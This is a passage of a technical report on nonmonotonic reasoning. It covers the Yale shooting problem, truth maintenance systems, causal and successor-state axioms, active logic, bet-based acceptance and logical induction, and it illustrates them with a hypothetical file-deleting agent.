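Every model must therefore contain at least one of the two exceptions, and there are models that contain only one. (The axioms also create exceptions for shots that are not part of the story, such as one fired straight after loading, but Hanks and McDermott compare only the events that take place.) This gives two minimal sets of exceptions:

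| | Expected reading | Anomalous reading |
|---|---|---|
| After loading (S₁) | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded |
| After waiting (S₂) | Alive, loaded | Alive, not loaded |
| After shooting (S₃) | Dead | Alive, not loaded |
| Only exception | Shooting exception | Waiting exception |

Hanks and McDermott show how a reasoner could arrive at each reading. If it works forwards from the earliest event, it assumes that the gun stays loaded during the wait and deduces that Fred dies. If it works backwards from the last event, it assumes that Fred stays alive through the shot. Axiom 3 then implies that the gun was not loaded. Since it had been loaded earlier, axiom 4 implies that it became unloaded during the wait.

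Nothing in the story explains why the gun would become unloaded. The reasoner infers that it did only because this avoids an exception later. An anomalous extension is one like this, which the formal rules permit but the known facts give no reason to believe.

### Why neither logic prefers the expected reading

Neither {shooting exception} nor {waiting exception} is a subset of the other, so both models are minimal under circumscription. Counting exceptions would not distinguish them either, because each set has one. A reasoner who accepts what is true in both models can conclude that Fred is alive just before the shot and either alive or dead after it.

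For default logic, Hanks and McDermott kept the four axioms and replaced circumscription with the rule : ¬AB(f, e, s) / ¬AB(f, e, s), which means "assume that nothing is an exception unless this contradicts what you believe". The rule is normal, so Reiter's theorem guarantees at least one extension, but here there are two. If the reasoner first assumes that waiting is not an exception, it can deduce that shooting is one, which blocks the rule for the shot. If it starts with the shot instead, it can deduce that waiting is an exception, which blocks the rule for the wait. Reiter's definition does not rank one extension above the other.

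The Nixon example also has two extensions, but its rules about Quakers and Republicans really do conflict, and Hanks and McDermott thought that no logic could be expected to settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. The shooting story has only one default, and everybody knows the answer. A reasoner that had worked out every consequence of the axioms would still have both extensions, so the problem is a failure to choose well between rival sets of assumptions, not unfinished reasoning.

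Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott did not use Reiter's own frame default, which is roughly "if a fact holds now and it is consistent that it holds after the event, conclude that it does". Their argument therefore did not show that Reiter's rule fails. The encyclopedia's version of the story uses a persistence rule much closer to Reiter's and still has the anomalous extension, so changing the default is not enough to remove it.

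### The same failure without time

Hanks and McDermott thought the remedy was to make assumptions in chronological order. Paul Morris showed in *Curing Anomalous Extensions* (1987) that the problem does not depend on time. His example is about Tweety, who is a bird and therefore an animal. Animals normally cannot fly, but those with wings are exceptions. Birds normally have wings.

We expect to conclude that Tweety has wings and is an exception to the rule about animals. But a reasoner can also start with the rule about animals and assume that Tweety is a normal one. Since winged animals are exceptions, Tweety must have no wings, and so he is an abnormal bird. Again there are two minimal sets with one exception each, and the examples match step by step:

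| | Shooting story | Tweety |
|---|---|---|
| Default that should apply | A loaded gun stays loaded during a wait | Birds have wings |
| Default that should give way | A living person stays alive through an event | Animals do not fly |
| Why it should give way | The gun is loaded | Tweety has wings |
| Anomalous conclusion | The gun unloaded itself | Tweety has no wings |

A preference based on the order of events cannot settle Tweety's case, because his having wings and his being an atypical animal do not happen one after the other. Ranking the rules by specificity would settle it, because birds are a narrower class than animals. But that ranking does not settle the shooting problem, because "loaded guns stay loaded" is not more specific than "living people stay alive".

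### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Morris noticed that the anomaly disappears when a programmer writes the story for Doyle's truth maintenance system in the natural way. That system labels each statement "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it has none. A statement and its negation can both be out, so "out" does not mean false.

A justification in Doyle's system can have an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every statement on the in-list is in and every statement on the out-list is out. The out-list lets the system reason by default. The system also requires well-founded support, so it must be possible to trace every belief back through its justifications without going in a circle. For example, "the shop is open" and "the lights are on" cannot be each other's only support.

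The shooting story needs these justifications:

| Conclusion | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded after loading | Empty | Empty |
| Loaded after waiting | Loaded after loading | Waiting exception |
| Shooting exception | Loaded after waiting | Empty |
| Dead after the shot | Loaded after waiting | Empty |
| Alive after the shot | Alive before the shot | Shooting exception |

The waiting exception does not appear in the first column, so the system has no justification for it and it must be out. The gun is therefore still loaded after waiting, which puts the shooting exception in and "alive after the shot" out. No other assignment obeys the rules. The anomalous reading would need the waiting exception to be in without a justification.

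Unlike a logical implication, a justification in Doyle's system works in only one direction. In logic, "if the gun is loaded, the shot is an exception" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the shot is not an exception, the gun is not loaded". The anomalous reading depends on using axioms 3 and 4 backwards in this way. Doyle's system can infer "shooting exception" from "loaded", but it cannot infer "not loaded" from "no shooting exception" unless somebody adds another justification.

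A programmer might reasonably want the system to infer that the gun must have come unloaded if Fred is alive after the shot. The programmer could easily add this as a justification for the waiting exception, with "loaded after loading" and "alive after the shot" on its in-list. There would then be two acceptable assignments. In the new one, the waiting exception is in because Fred is alive, and Fred is alive because the gun was not loaded and so the shooting exception is out. This argument is circular, but the requirement of well-founded support only forbids circles among beliefs that are in, and this circle passes through beliefs that are out. Doyle's system therefore avoids the anomaly only if it is given no justifications for reasoning backwards from a default conclusion.

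The drawback of this is that the General Diagnostic Engine needed a backward step to find its second conflict. That step was sound because it started from a meter reading. In the shooting story, the backward step starts from the assumption that Fred survives, for which there is no evidence.

### Learning that Fred survived

Suppose we see Fred walking about after the shot. If the axioms are right, the gun was not loaded when it was fired. The waiting exception is no longer strange to believe, because it explains how he survived.

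Doyle's system can make this change without a backward justification. The observation puts "alive after the shot" in, while the existing justifications keep "dead after the shot" in. A programmer will have marked the two together as a contradiction. The system then traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking. Fred's death depends on the gun having stayed loaded, which depends on the waiting exception being out, so the system adds a justification that puts the waiting exception in. "Loaded after waiting" then goes out, along with the shooting exception and "dead after the shot".

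The second reading returns, this time supported by an observation. In a longer story, the conclusion that Fred died might also depend on the assumptions that the bullet was live and the aim was good, and the records would not show which assumption to give up.

Morris pointed out that a justification with an out-list resembles a default rule that is not normal. The persistence of the loaded gun could be written as

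Loaded after loading : ¬Waiting exception / Loaded after waiting

If rules like this one replace axiom 4, default logic gives only the expected extension, in which the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The remaining axioms don't imply the waiting exception, so the rule always applies.

With this rule, the theory has no extension if Fred turns out to be alive. Together with axiom 3 and the fact that nobody is both dead and alive, his survival implies that the gun was not loaded after the wait. But without axiom 4, nothing implies the waiting exception, so the rule still applies and yields the conclusion that the gun was loaded. A consistent guess at the extension therefore leads to a contradiction, while an inconsistent guess blocks the rule and leads back to a consistent set of beliefs. Neither guess reproduces itself, as an extension must. The rule "if it is consistent that p, conclude not-p"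 has no extension for the same reason.

Someone could repair the theory by adding the waiting exception by hand. Doyle's system adds it automatically, as part of handling the contradiction. For an agent that will sometimes be wrong about the world, this is a considerable advantage over the default rules.

### Later systems with one-way rules

Several later systems also succeed by restricting backward reasoning. Lifschitz describes how logic programming revived Reiter's frame default. In a logic program, the designer writes an action's effect as a one-way inference rule instead of an implication, so "If the gun is loaded, shooting kills Fred" has no contrapositive, and the frame default gives the right answer. *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance* encodes the story in this style and finds a single answer set, the logic-programming counterpart of an extension, in which Fred dies. If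 we added the bare fact that Fred had survived to such a program, it would have no answer set, for the same reason as before.

Pollock's reasoner gets the same result by ranking arguments. According to *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, an inference from a known cause defeats an inference that something will stay as it is. The loaded gun is a known cause of death, so it defeats the inference that Fred stays alive, but no known cause defeats the inference that the gun stays loaded.

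*Reasoning about Action* (2011) is closer to assumption tracking because it treats the persistence of each fact as an explicit assumption in a system of arguments and counterarguments. This system also has only the intended extension. According to the paper, the anomalous extension arises because minimising abnormality fails to separate exceptions that have a reasonable cause from those a reasoner invents to keep a set of beliefs consistent.

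### The story in a basic ATMS

An ATMS also uses one-way justifications, so we might expect it to avoid the anomaly as Doyle's system does. The encoding that follows is original to this report.

A basic ATMS has no out-lists, so each default has to become an assumption. Let A be "the gun stays loaded during the wait" and B be "Fred stays alive through the shot". To keep the example short, we treat it as known that Fred is alive when the shooter fires. The problem solver sends these justifications:

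- Loaded after loading, with nothing else required
- Loaded after loading and A → loaded after waiting
- Loaded after waiting → dead after the shot
- Alive before the shot and B → alive after the shot
- Dead after the shot and alive after the shot → contradiction

The ATMS gives these labels:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Loaded after loading | { } (no assumptions needed) |
| Loaded after waiting | {A} |
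| Dead after the shot | {A} |
| Alive after the shot | {B} |
| Contradiction | {A, B}, stored as a nogood |

The anomalous environment {B}, in which Fred survives, appears again. {A} and {B} are each consistent, but {A, B} is not. The ATMS does not derive that the gun unloaded itself, because no justification leads to that statement, but it cannot derive that the gun is loaded either.

In Doyle's system, the belief that Fred stays alive must go out if the shooting exception is in. In the ATMS, that belief is an assumption, B, which needs no support. The nogood {A, B} records that A (the gun stays loaded) and B cannot both be true, but not that a loaded gun defeats B. Doyle's system kept that information in the out-list, which the translation to the ATMS does not preserve.

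Adding probabilities the way the General Diagnostic Engine does would not necessarily favor the intended reading, in which the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Suppose a gun comes unloaded during a short wait one time in a thousand, and a person dies during an average event one time in a thousand. If the program treats these failures as independent, it will give this reading and the one in which the gun comes unloaded a probability of about 50% each. If the probability that Fred dies instead depends on whether the gun is loaded, as it should, the gun is still loaded with probability 0.999 and Fred very probably dies.

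The ATMS deals well with the news that Fred survived. The observation contradicts "dead after the shot", so {A} becomes a nogood and only {B} remains. The ATMS does not need to backtrack, because it had kept both readings. An agent could also use the labels before anybody fires, to see that Fred dies under a consistent set of assumptions and that his survival depends on B. The agent would still need some other way to tell that it should not assume B.

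### Putting exceptions as late as possible

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which exceptions happen as late as possible. In the shooting story, the waiting exception comes before the shooting exception, so this preference selects the reading in which Fred dies. Shoham built the preference into his logic of chronological ignorance, which Tin (1990) set out to make computable in *Computing with Causal Theories*. Lifschitz separately extended circumscription so that a designer could specify the order in which to minimise exceptions.

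This works for predictions but fails when the agent has to explain a past event. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, describe a murder mystery adapted from Henry Kautz. Fred is alive at the start, and we do not know whether the gun is loaded. Somebody shoots, then waits, and Fred is found dead. The obvious explanation is that the gun was loaded and the shot killed him. But a reasoner that places exceptions as late as possible concludes that Fred survived the shot and died during the wait. Placing exceptions as early as possible would put his death at the shot, but Baker and Ginsberg note that the reasoner still could not conclude that the gun had been loaded.

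Hanks and McDermott objected more broadly that if a designer has to work out the right preference first and then find a circumscription axiom that produces it, the preference determines the conclusions and the axiom adds little. They wrote that such axioms "usually wind up as hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

### Writing down what causes what

The most obvious fault in the anomalous reading is that nothing causes the gun to unload, and Shoham's ordering does not take this into account. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (1987), Lifschitz wrote axioms that state directly which actions cause which changes. A fact can then change only if some action causes it to, and the reasoner minimises the causes. McCarthy included Lifschitz's axioms for the shooting story in an appendix to *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987).

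Waiting causes nothing, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. The same axioms solve the murder mystery, because Fred's death needs a cause and the only possible one, without adding a causal law, is a shot from a loaded gun.

Problems arise when actions have indirect effects. Baker and Ginsberg add the rule that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. Shooting causes "alive" to become false, and the reasoner should infer that it also causes "dead" to become true. But if the story includes a loading action, there is another minimal reading, in which loading the gun kills Fred. Since he is already dead when the shot is fired, the reasoner does not need a law that shooting causes death. In 1989, Baker and Ginsberg judged that none of the proposed ways to exclude this reading was completely satisfactory.

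An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case about a car. If the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, the engine runs. Equally, if the ignition is on and the engine is not running, the battery is dead, which is how a mechanic might explain why a car failed to start. But in one of the formal languages that Lifschitz later developed with Michael Gelfond, adding this second law creates a reading in which turning the key kills the battery. The reasoner presumes that the engine, which was not running before, is still not running, and infers a dead battery to explain why. Hudson Turner's later theory marks facts as "caused" so that a designer can write laws that work only from cause to effect, though even this is described in the encyclopedia as not fully satisfactory.

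Causes also matter when an agent judges whether an action will succeed, as in McCarthy's rule that a boat is usable unless something prevents it. Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* gives a counterexample, modelled on the shooting story, in which minimising the obstacles to all actions at once gives the wrong result because it too ignores causation.

### The objection that the axioms were at fault

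A published review of *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), the journal version of the shooting paper, argued that Hanks and McDermott had caused the problem by never defining a situation. The reviewer proposed treating a situation as a pair of facts, such as (alive, loaded). This gives only four situations, and Fred is in the same one whenever he is alive and the gun is loaded.

This changes which exceptions are minimal. The situation (alive, loaded) exists, and axiom 3 makes shooting in it an exception whatever happens during the wait. A reading in which the gun unloads itself adds the waiting exception without removing the shooting one, so only the expected reading is minimal. The reviewer concluded that the supposed inability of nonmonotonic logic to represent such reasoning "remains, at best, unproved", and added that researchers in program verification already handled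 the same kind of prediction in ordinary monotonic logic.

Baker and Ginsberg found another fault in the original axioms, which include no rule that a dead person is not alive. Even in the expected reading, the reasoner can therefore conclude that Fred is DEAD but not that he is no longer ALIVE.

These criticisms of the axioms are fair, and a better definition of a situation does remove the anomaly from this story. They do less to answer the complaint about method. Hanks and McDermott's axioms looked natural to experts but meant something the experts did not intend, and many attempted repairs had the same defect. The reviewer's definition also has no effect on the Tweety example, which contains no situations.

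### Baker's policy

Andrew Baker found a similar solution using circumscription. The usual policy lets the facts that hold in each situation vary while keeping fixed the situation each action leads to. Baker instead kept the facts in each situation fixed and let the results of actions vary. He also added axioms to guarantee that a situation exists for every combination of facts.

He and Ginsberg then developed a version that attaches each exception to a state, meaning a list of which facts are true, rather than to the history that led to it. In every model, shooting is an exception in the state (alive, loaded), so letting the gun unload only adds to the exceptions. This version solves the original story and the murder mystery, where the gun must have been loaded because any other explanation would need a further exception.

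Assuming that a situation exists for every combination of facts causes a contradiction in the blocks example, because some situation would then have two blocks in the same place, which the laws of the example forbid. Baker and Ginsberg resolved this by adding a predicate for impossible combinations and minimising it before everything else. They admit that the method is fairly restrictive, because the designer must supply a complete description of every state. If the designer left out the link to the order database, a safe state and a disastrous one would have the same description.

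### Successor-state axioms

Reiter's own later solution, published in 1991, does without defaults. For each fact, the designer writes one axiom that gives all the conditions under which it is true after an action. If a is any action, two such axioms for the shooting story are:

- T(LOADED, RESULT(a, s)) ↔ a = LOAD ∨ [T(LOADED, s) ∧ a ≠ UNLOAD]
- T(ALIVE, RESULT(a, s)) ↔ T(ALIVE, s) ∧ ¬[a = SHOOT ∧ T(LOADED, s)]

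The first axiom means that the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading, or if the gun was already loaded and the action was not unloading. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun stays loaded. The second axiom then implies that Fred is dead after the shot. This follows by ordinary deduction, so there is no alternative outcome to exclude. The axioms also solve the murder mystery, since Fred can die only from a shot from a loaded gun.

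The idea came from earlier work that listed the possible explanations for a change. Schubert's *monotonic solution of the frame problem* takes an example from Andrew Haas: if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. This one axiom replaces many frame axioms, but it is true only if nobody can knock the object out of the robot's hand.

Fred's survival is therefore a problem for successor-state axioms. The axioms imply that Fred is dead after someone loads the gun, waits and shoots, so the agent has a contradiction if he is alive. Somebody may have removed the bullet while the shooter was looking away, but Brachman and Levesque (2005) list hidden outside actions and unnamed events among the things that this version of the formalism cannot represent. The assumption that the designer has listed every cause remains, but it is now part of the axioms, so the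 agent cannot withdraw it.

These axioms make it easy to write down what stays the same, but inferring it still takes much computation, a distinction Thielscher (1999) draws in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*. An agent that wants to know all of its 1,000 facts after a 20-step plan may have to apply an axiom 20,000 times, mostly to learn that nothing has changed.

### McDermott's loss of confidence

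McDermott had helped found nonmonotonic logic, publishing one of the first versions with Doyle in 1980. In the shooting paper, he and Hanks had already accused the field, themselves included, of wishful thinking about what the formal definitions would deliver. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he went further, giving up on the larger project of first writing down common-sense knowledge in logic and later working out how a program would use it. He had come to think that little everyday reasoning is deduction or close to it, and that a theory of what people know could not be developed separately from a theory of how they think.

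Baker and Ginsberg hoped that their solution was simple enough to weaken some of these arguments. They also claimed that it was more robust than the procedure Hanks and McDermott had proposed in place of logic for predicting the effects of actions, because it did not require a designer to list every fact that an action makes false. The later success of the frame default in logic programming suggests that McDermott gave up too early on some of the tools. His point about process has held up better, since the frame default succeeded only once programmers could control the direction in which a program draws inferences.

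### Planning by the anomalous extension

Suppose the clean-up program on the file server has a trial mode, which only lists the files it would delete, and a delete mode, which deletes them. The agent switches the program to delete mode for a job on the temporary folder, waits for some users to log off, and then considers running it on the customer records to get a list of old files. Delete mode corresponds to the loaded gun and the customer records to Fred.

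An agent that plans by the anomalous extension believes that the program went back to trial mode during the wait, so it expects the records to survive. It runs the program and deletes them. If it is looking for a safe way to run the program in delete mode, it may add a wait on purpose, since waiting makes the program harmless in that extension. A planner that accepts any extension in which its goal succeeds is especially likely to make this mistake, because it searches for assumptions under which a bad plan appears to work.

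A sceptical agent believes neither that the records will survive nor that they will be lost. If it acts only when it can establish that an action is safe, it will leave the records alone, but it will also be unable to do its ordinary work. According to the encyclopedia, a planner built on these defaults could not verify a sensible plan to shoot Fred, and would fail in all but the simplest cases. Similarly, the agent could not conclude that switching to delete mode, waiting and running the program on the temporary folder would free any space. If it instead avoids only actions it believes are harmful, it will run the program on the customer records, because it has not concluded that this would do harm.

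Assumption records would help if the agent consulted them before acting. The label of "the records survive" would contain the assumption that the records stay intact while a deletion program runs on them. The agent could test that assumption in a fraction of a second by checking the program's current mode. Without that check, it would learn that the program had stayed in delete mode only after files were missing.

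## Assuming an unproven mathematical statement or giving it a probability

The anomalous extension in the shooting story would mislead even a reasoner that had worked out every consequence of its axioms. The file-server agent, by contrast, has not finished working out whether the clean-up program is harmless. It can assume that the program is harmless and watch for a refutation, or it can give that claim a probability.

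### Programs that never halt

Suppose the company wants to run the clean-up program every night on whatever files have arrived. The agent now needs the folder-name subroutine to be sound for every possible input, of any length. It writes a checker that feeds the subroutine each possible input in turn and halts at the first blank name. Assuming the subroutine always returns something, the subroutine is sound exactly when the checker never halts.

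The agent starts the checker and assumes that it will never halt. If the assumption is true, the agent is right from the beginning. If it is false, the checker eventually halts and the agent retracts the assumption, which is the only revision it has to make.

Suppose the agent had instead assumed that the checker would halt. If this is wrong, the checker runs for ever, and the agent can never discover the mistake by running it, because a program that has run for a year may still halt tomorrow. A proof might reveal the mistake, but for some programs that run for ever, the agent's axioms are too weak to prove that they do.

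Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold worked out the theory of trial-and-error procedures in two papers published in 1965. Such a procedure may change its answer a finite number of times, and it is correct if its last answer is right. Unlike an ordinary decision procedure, it need not indicate which answer is the last. No ordinary program can solve the halting problem, but a trial-and-error procedure can. It starts with the answer "never halts" and changes it to "halts" if the program it is testing halts.

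Putnam also counted how many times a trial-and-error procedure must change its answer. "This program never halts" needs at most one change. "Program A halts and program B does not" may need two, because the answer starts as no, becomes yes when A halts, and returns to no if B halts as well. No trial-and-error procedure eventually settles on the right answer for every program when the statement is "this program halts on every input". An agent that wanted to know whether the clean-up program always finishes therefore could not count on ever settling on the right answer.

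Limiting how many times an agent can change its mind does not limit how long it can hold a false belief. If the first counterexample is input number 40 billion and the checker tests a million inputs a second, the agent holds a false belief for about eleven hours. No program can calculate in advance a long enough wait for every case, because it would solve the halting problem. We could run any program for that long and see whether it had stopped.

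Eventual correction is good enough for a mathematician with a list of conjectures, who can cross one out at any time. But the agent acts on its answer the first night, and if the clean-up program meets the bad input then, it will empty the disk before the checker reaches that input. Observation can correct the assumption that the subroutine is sound, but that assumption also permits the dangerous action. The opposite assumption would keep the files safe, but if the subroutine is sound and nobody can prove it, the agent will never run the program.

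### Active logic

Active logic, which Perlis and his colleagues developed from step-logic, makes "not yet refuted" part of the reasoning. It assumes that a reasoner in the world never reaches a finished set of conclusions. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis complained that logicians usually study a "final tray" into which all the theorems eventually drop, ignoring when each one arrives.

Goldberg and Perlis, in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, give a small example of how beliefs build up instead. The arrow means "implies".

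| Step | Beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), A, A → B, B → C, B → D |
| 2 | Now(2), the same rules and A, and B |
| 3 | Now(3), everything else from step 2, and C and D |

At step 2 the agent does not yet believe C, although C follows from its beliefs. A program can store this form of logical uncertainty.

The rule about birds becomes "if X is a bird, and 'X does not fly' is not in the knowledge base, conclude that X flies". As in Doyle's truth maintenance system, a look-up replaces Reiter's consistency check. The look-up always finishes because the knowledge base is finite.

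Goldberg and Perlis use prime numbers to illustrate the passage of time. After a little thought, one of them sees that 79 is prime. They leave 779,779,779 open, remarking that it will take a long time unless there is a quick trick. Adding the digits is such a trick, since they sum to 69 and the number is therefore divisible by 3. An agent with the rule "assume a number is prime until you find a factor" would have accepted 779,779,779 as prime, and how long it believed this would have depended on whether it thought of adding the digits.

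When a belief and its negation are both present at one step, active logic carries neither forward and records the contradiction at the next step. The agent can then reason about what went wrong. In another of Goldberg and Perlis's examples, an agent believes that all molluscs have shells and that cephalopods, which are molluscs, do not. It learns that X is a mollusc and concludes that X has a shell. Then it learns that X is a cephalopod, concludes that X has no shell, notices the contradiction, and decides to treat the rule about molluscs as a default.

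At step 2, the file-server agent might find no statement that the program is harmful and conclude that the program is harmless. If its tracing then yields "the program is harmful" at step 900, it drops both statements at step 901 and records the contradiction. The reasons for each statement remain in its knowledge base, so it still has to decide which one to restore.

Active logic thus gives the agent a feasible test and an orderly way to revise its beliefs. But the look-up returns the same result at step 2, before any tracing, as at step 899, after hours of it. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs a measure of how thoroughly it has searched, which it must then compare with what it could lose by being wrong.

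### Conclusions as bets

Suppose an action gains 1 if an assumption is true and loses 100 if it is false. If the assumption has probability p, the action gains p − 100(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is greater than 100/101, or about 99.01%, a threshold that a default rule does not take into account. Even at 99%, the agent loses 0.01 on average each time it acts.

*Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Kadie, 2013), written in about 1988 and put online much later, proposes treating every tentative conclusion as a decision to bet. The agent accepts a statement if its probability, given the evidence, is above the break-even point set by the stakes. In Kadie's example, the agent is offered a bet that a revolver with one bullet and five empty chambers will not fire after the cylinder is spun. If the agent stands to win or lose a dollar, the break-even probability is 1/2 and the chance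 of winning is 5/6, so it should accept. If it stands to win a dollar or lose its life, the break-even probability approaches 1 as the value of its life grows without limit, so it should refuse. Kadie points out that most nonmonotonic systems would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

The proposal makes the agent bold or cautious depending on the stakes, which no fixed choice between credulous and sceptical inference can do. Judea Pearl, whom Kadie cites, objected that in everyday life considering payoffs takes more effort than it is worth. That is a fair argument for relying on a default about whether the car will start, but a much weaker one when a single mistake can destroy the customer records.

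Betting also gives the agent a way to value its search. Suppose that 5% of subroutines like this one are faulty, and that the stakes are again 1 against 100. If the agent searches and finds nothing, the remaining chance of a fault depends on how good the search was:

| Share of faults the search would catch | Chance of a fault if it finds none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 81% | 0.99% |
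| 90% | 0.5% |

The agent breaks even when its search for a refutation is 81% thorough. Acting on the statement is worthwhile only if the search is more thorough than that, because otherwise "not yet refuted" is too weak a reason to act. This test falls between a bare look-up and a full consistency check, and the agent can use it to decide when to stop searching.

The table relies on two assumed numbers, the 5% and the share of faults caught. Kadie's method cannot supply them, because it adds up the probabilities of all possible worlds consistent with what the agent knows, and assumes that computation takes no time or resources. Kadie's agent is therefore logically omniscient, and would give "the program is harmless" a probability of 0 or 1.

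### Logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant and his colleagues set out to define what makes the probabilities given to unproven mathematical statements reasonable. They treat each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy and sell at that price. A price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover also publishes more theorems each day. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.

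The traders are programs that see past prices and decide what to buy and sell. On day n, each can run only for a time polynomial in n. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Until the proof appeared, the trader would risk 50 cents a day. After that, each new share would be certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profits would grow without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore raise the price.

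Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Garrabrant and colleagues take two sentences that can't be proved, although it can be proved that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents, spending $5. At least one set of shares is worth $10, so the trader has gained at least $5 without learning which sentence is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would give the probability that a sentence is provable, whereas in this kind of market the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to 1 even if neither has a proof.

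The criterion values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that agrees with the theorems published so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These assignments may contain contradictions that nobody has found. This avoids a puzzle that LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* describes. Suppose I give a 50% chance to each of "the googolth digit of π is odd" and "the googolth digit of π is even". One of these is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that I will win a billion dollars. A bet on the digit would then seem to be worth at least $500 million. The mistake is to use an implication that the reasoner has not derived.

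Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds traders from a list of all traders, limits their budgets, merges them into a single trader, and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whatever the outcome.

#### What holds in the limit

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept moving back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price approaches 1 if the axioms prove the sentence, 0 if they refute it, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 if they do neither.

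A logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, can become confident in a pattern of provable statements before a reasoner that waits for proofs could accept them. Suppose a code generator writes one subroutine a night. Each is provably sound, but the proofs grow so long that the prover falls years behind. If the generator is fast, the probability that the inductor assigns on night n to the nth subroutine being sound approaches 1 as n grows.

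It does the same for programs that halt, and for programs that provably do not. If programs run forever but there is no proof that they do, it eventually gives almost no probability to the claim that they halt within any number of steps that can be computed beforehand.

If a single checker runs forever but this can't be proved, the simple assumption "it never halts" is correct from the start, while the logical inductor never becomes certain. For programs that do halt, the assumption can be wrong for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues make this comparison for contradictory sets of axioms. A program that assumes axioms are consistent until it finds a contradiction will keep some contradictory sets for a very long time. A logical inductor comes to give the consistency of such sets a low probability early if they belong to a sequence that is easy to generate, even when the shortest proof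 of a contradiction is very long.

#### What does not hold by a deadline

None of these guarantees ensures that the probabilities are reasonable on a particular night, such as the one when the disk fills up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if we set all its probabilities on day 23 to zero. This is because the criterion rules out only unlimited profits, and one bad day allows a limited profit.

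We also can't calculate when the probabilities will become good. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then search for a proof while checking whether the price was ever outside a margin after the day named for it. If the sentence were unprovable, its price would settle below $1, and we would eventually find such a margin. One of the two searches would always end, so we could decide which sentences have proofs, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

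Logical induction therefore has the same weakness as the trial-and-error procedure, although it behaves better before it converges. The file-server agent needs to know whether its probability tonight is above 100/101, and it cannot use a long-run guarantee to judge how far to trust tonight's figure.

#### Work since 2016

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) extends logical induction from beliefs to decisions. It covers agents that face one decision problem after another, including bets on digits of π and games against other agents. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predicted high rewards materialize. But if testing a hypothesis means doing what it recommends, this requirement is dangerous when a single mistake can't be undone, because some hypothesis will predict a high reward for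 running the clean-up program on the customer records.

Other work adds deadlines to the bets. In *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025), Alice stakes 50 units that Bob will have no proof of a statement by a set time, and Bob stakes 10 that he will. Their stakes imply a probability of 10/60, or about 17%, that he will have one. If Daria secretly finds a proof, she will bet as much as she can, which will push the apparent probability towards 1. Such a market estimates the chance that someone will have a proof by the deadline, which can differ from the chance that the statement is true. For example, the chance that somebody will prove the clean-up program dangerous in the next ten minutes may be tiny even if the program is certain to wipe the disk.

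*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as a way for an agent to assign a degree of confidence to a claim about an unfamiliar program before any proof is available. The guarantees have not changed since 2016, and it is still unclear how to approximate the algorithm efficiently without losing them.

### Two hundred small risks

So far the agent has relied on one assumption at a time. Suppose the clean-up program has 200 subroutines, and the agent is 99% sure that each is sound. If faults in different subroutines are independent, the chance that all 200 are sound is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An agent that accepts any statement at least 99% likely would accept that each subroutine is sound. If it then combined these 200 statements by ordinary logic, it would conclude that the whole program is sound, which is probably false. To reach 100/101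 for the whole program, it would need to be about 99.995% sure of each subroutine.

In the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, this leads to a contradiction. In Kadie's version, a lottery has 10,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A reasoner can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose, but together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which the reasoner knows is false. The zookeeper with a thousand birds was in the same position.

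All 200 subroutines could be sound, so assuming that they are creates no contradiction. An agent that tests its assumptions only for consistency would therefore miss this form of the problem.

David Poole applied the paradox to default rules in a 1989 paper, *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us about Default Reasoning*. Roughly, he argued that a reasoner may have rules such as that birds normally fly, nest off the ground and are of middling size, while every kind of bird is an exception to at least one rule. Suppose the reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird. It concludes that Tweety flies, and so is not a penguin, and that Tweety nests off the ground, and so is not a sandpiper. Once it has used all the rules, it has ruled out every kind of bird.

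A reasoner cannot apply each of these rules separately, combine the results freely, and remain consistent. Default logic produces several extensions, as it did for the zookeeper's birds, and if every rule contributes to the contradiction, a sceptical reasoner can no longer conclude even that Tweety flies. The problem comes from adding knowledge, so a designer who listed every kind of bird and its peculiarity would end up with a program that concluded less.

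In Kadie's solution, the agent may bet that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose, but it may not infer from these that "both lose" is a good bet. It has to work out the probability of "both lose" directly. This is sound, but an agent planning this way would have to go back to the full set of possible worlds for every new combination.

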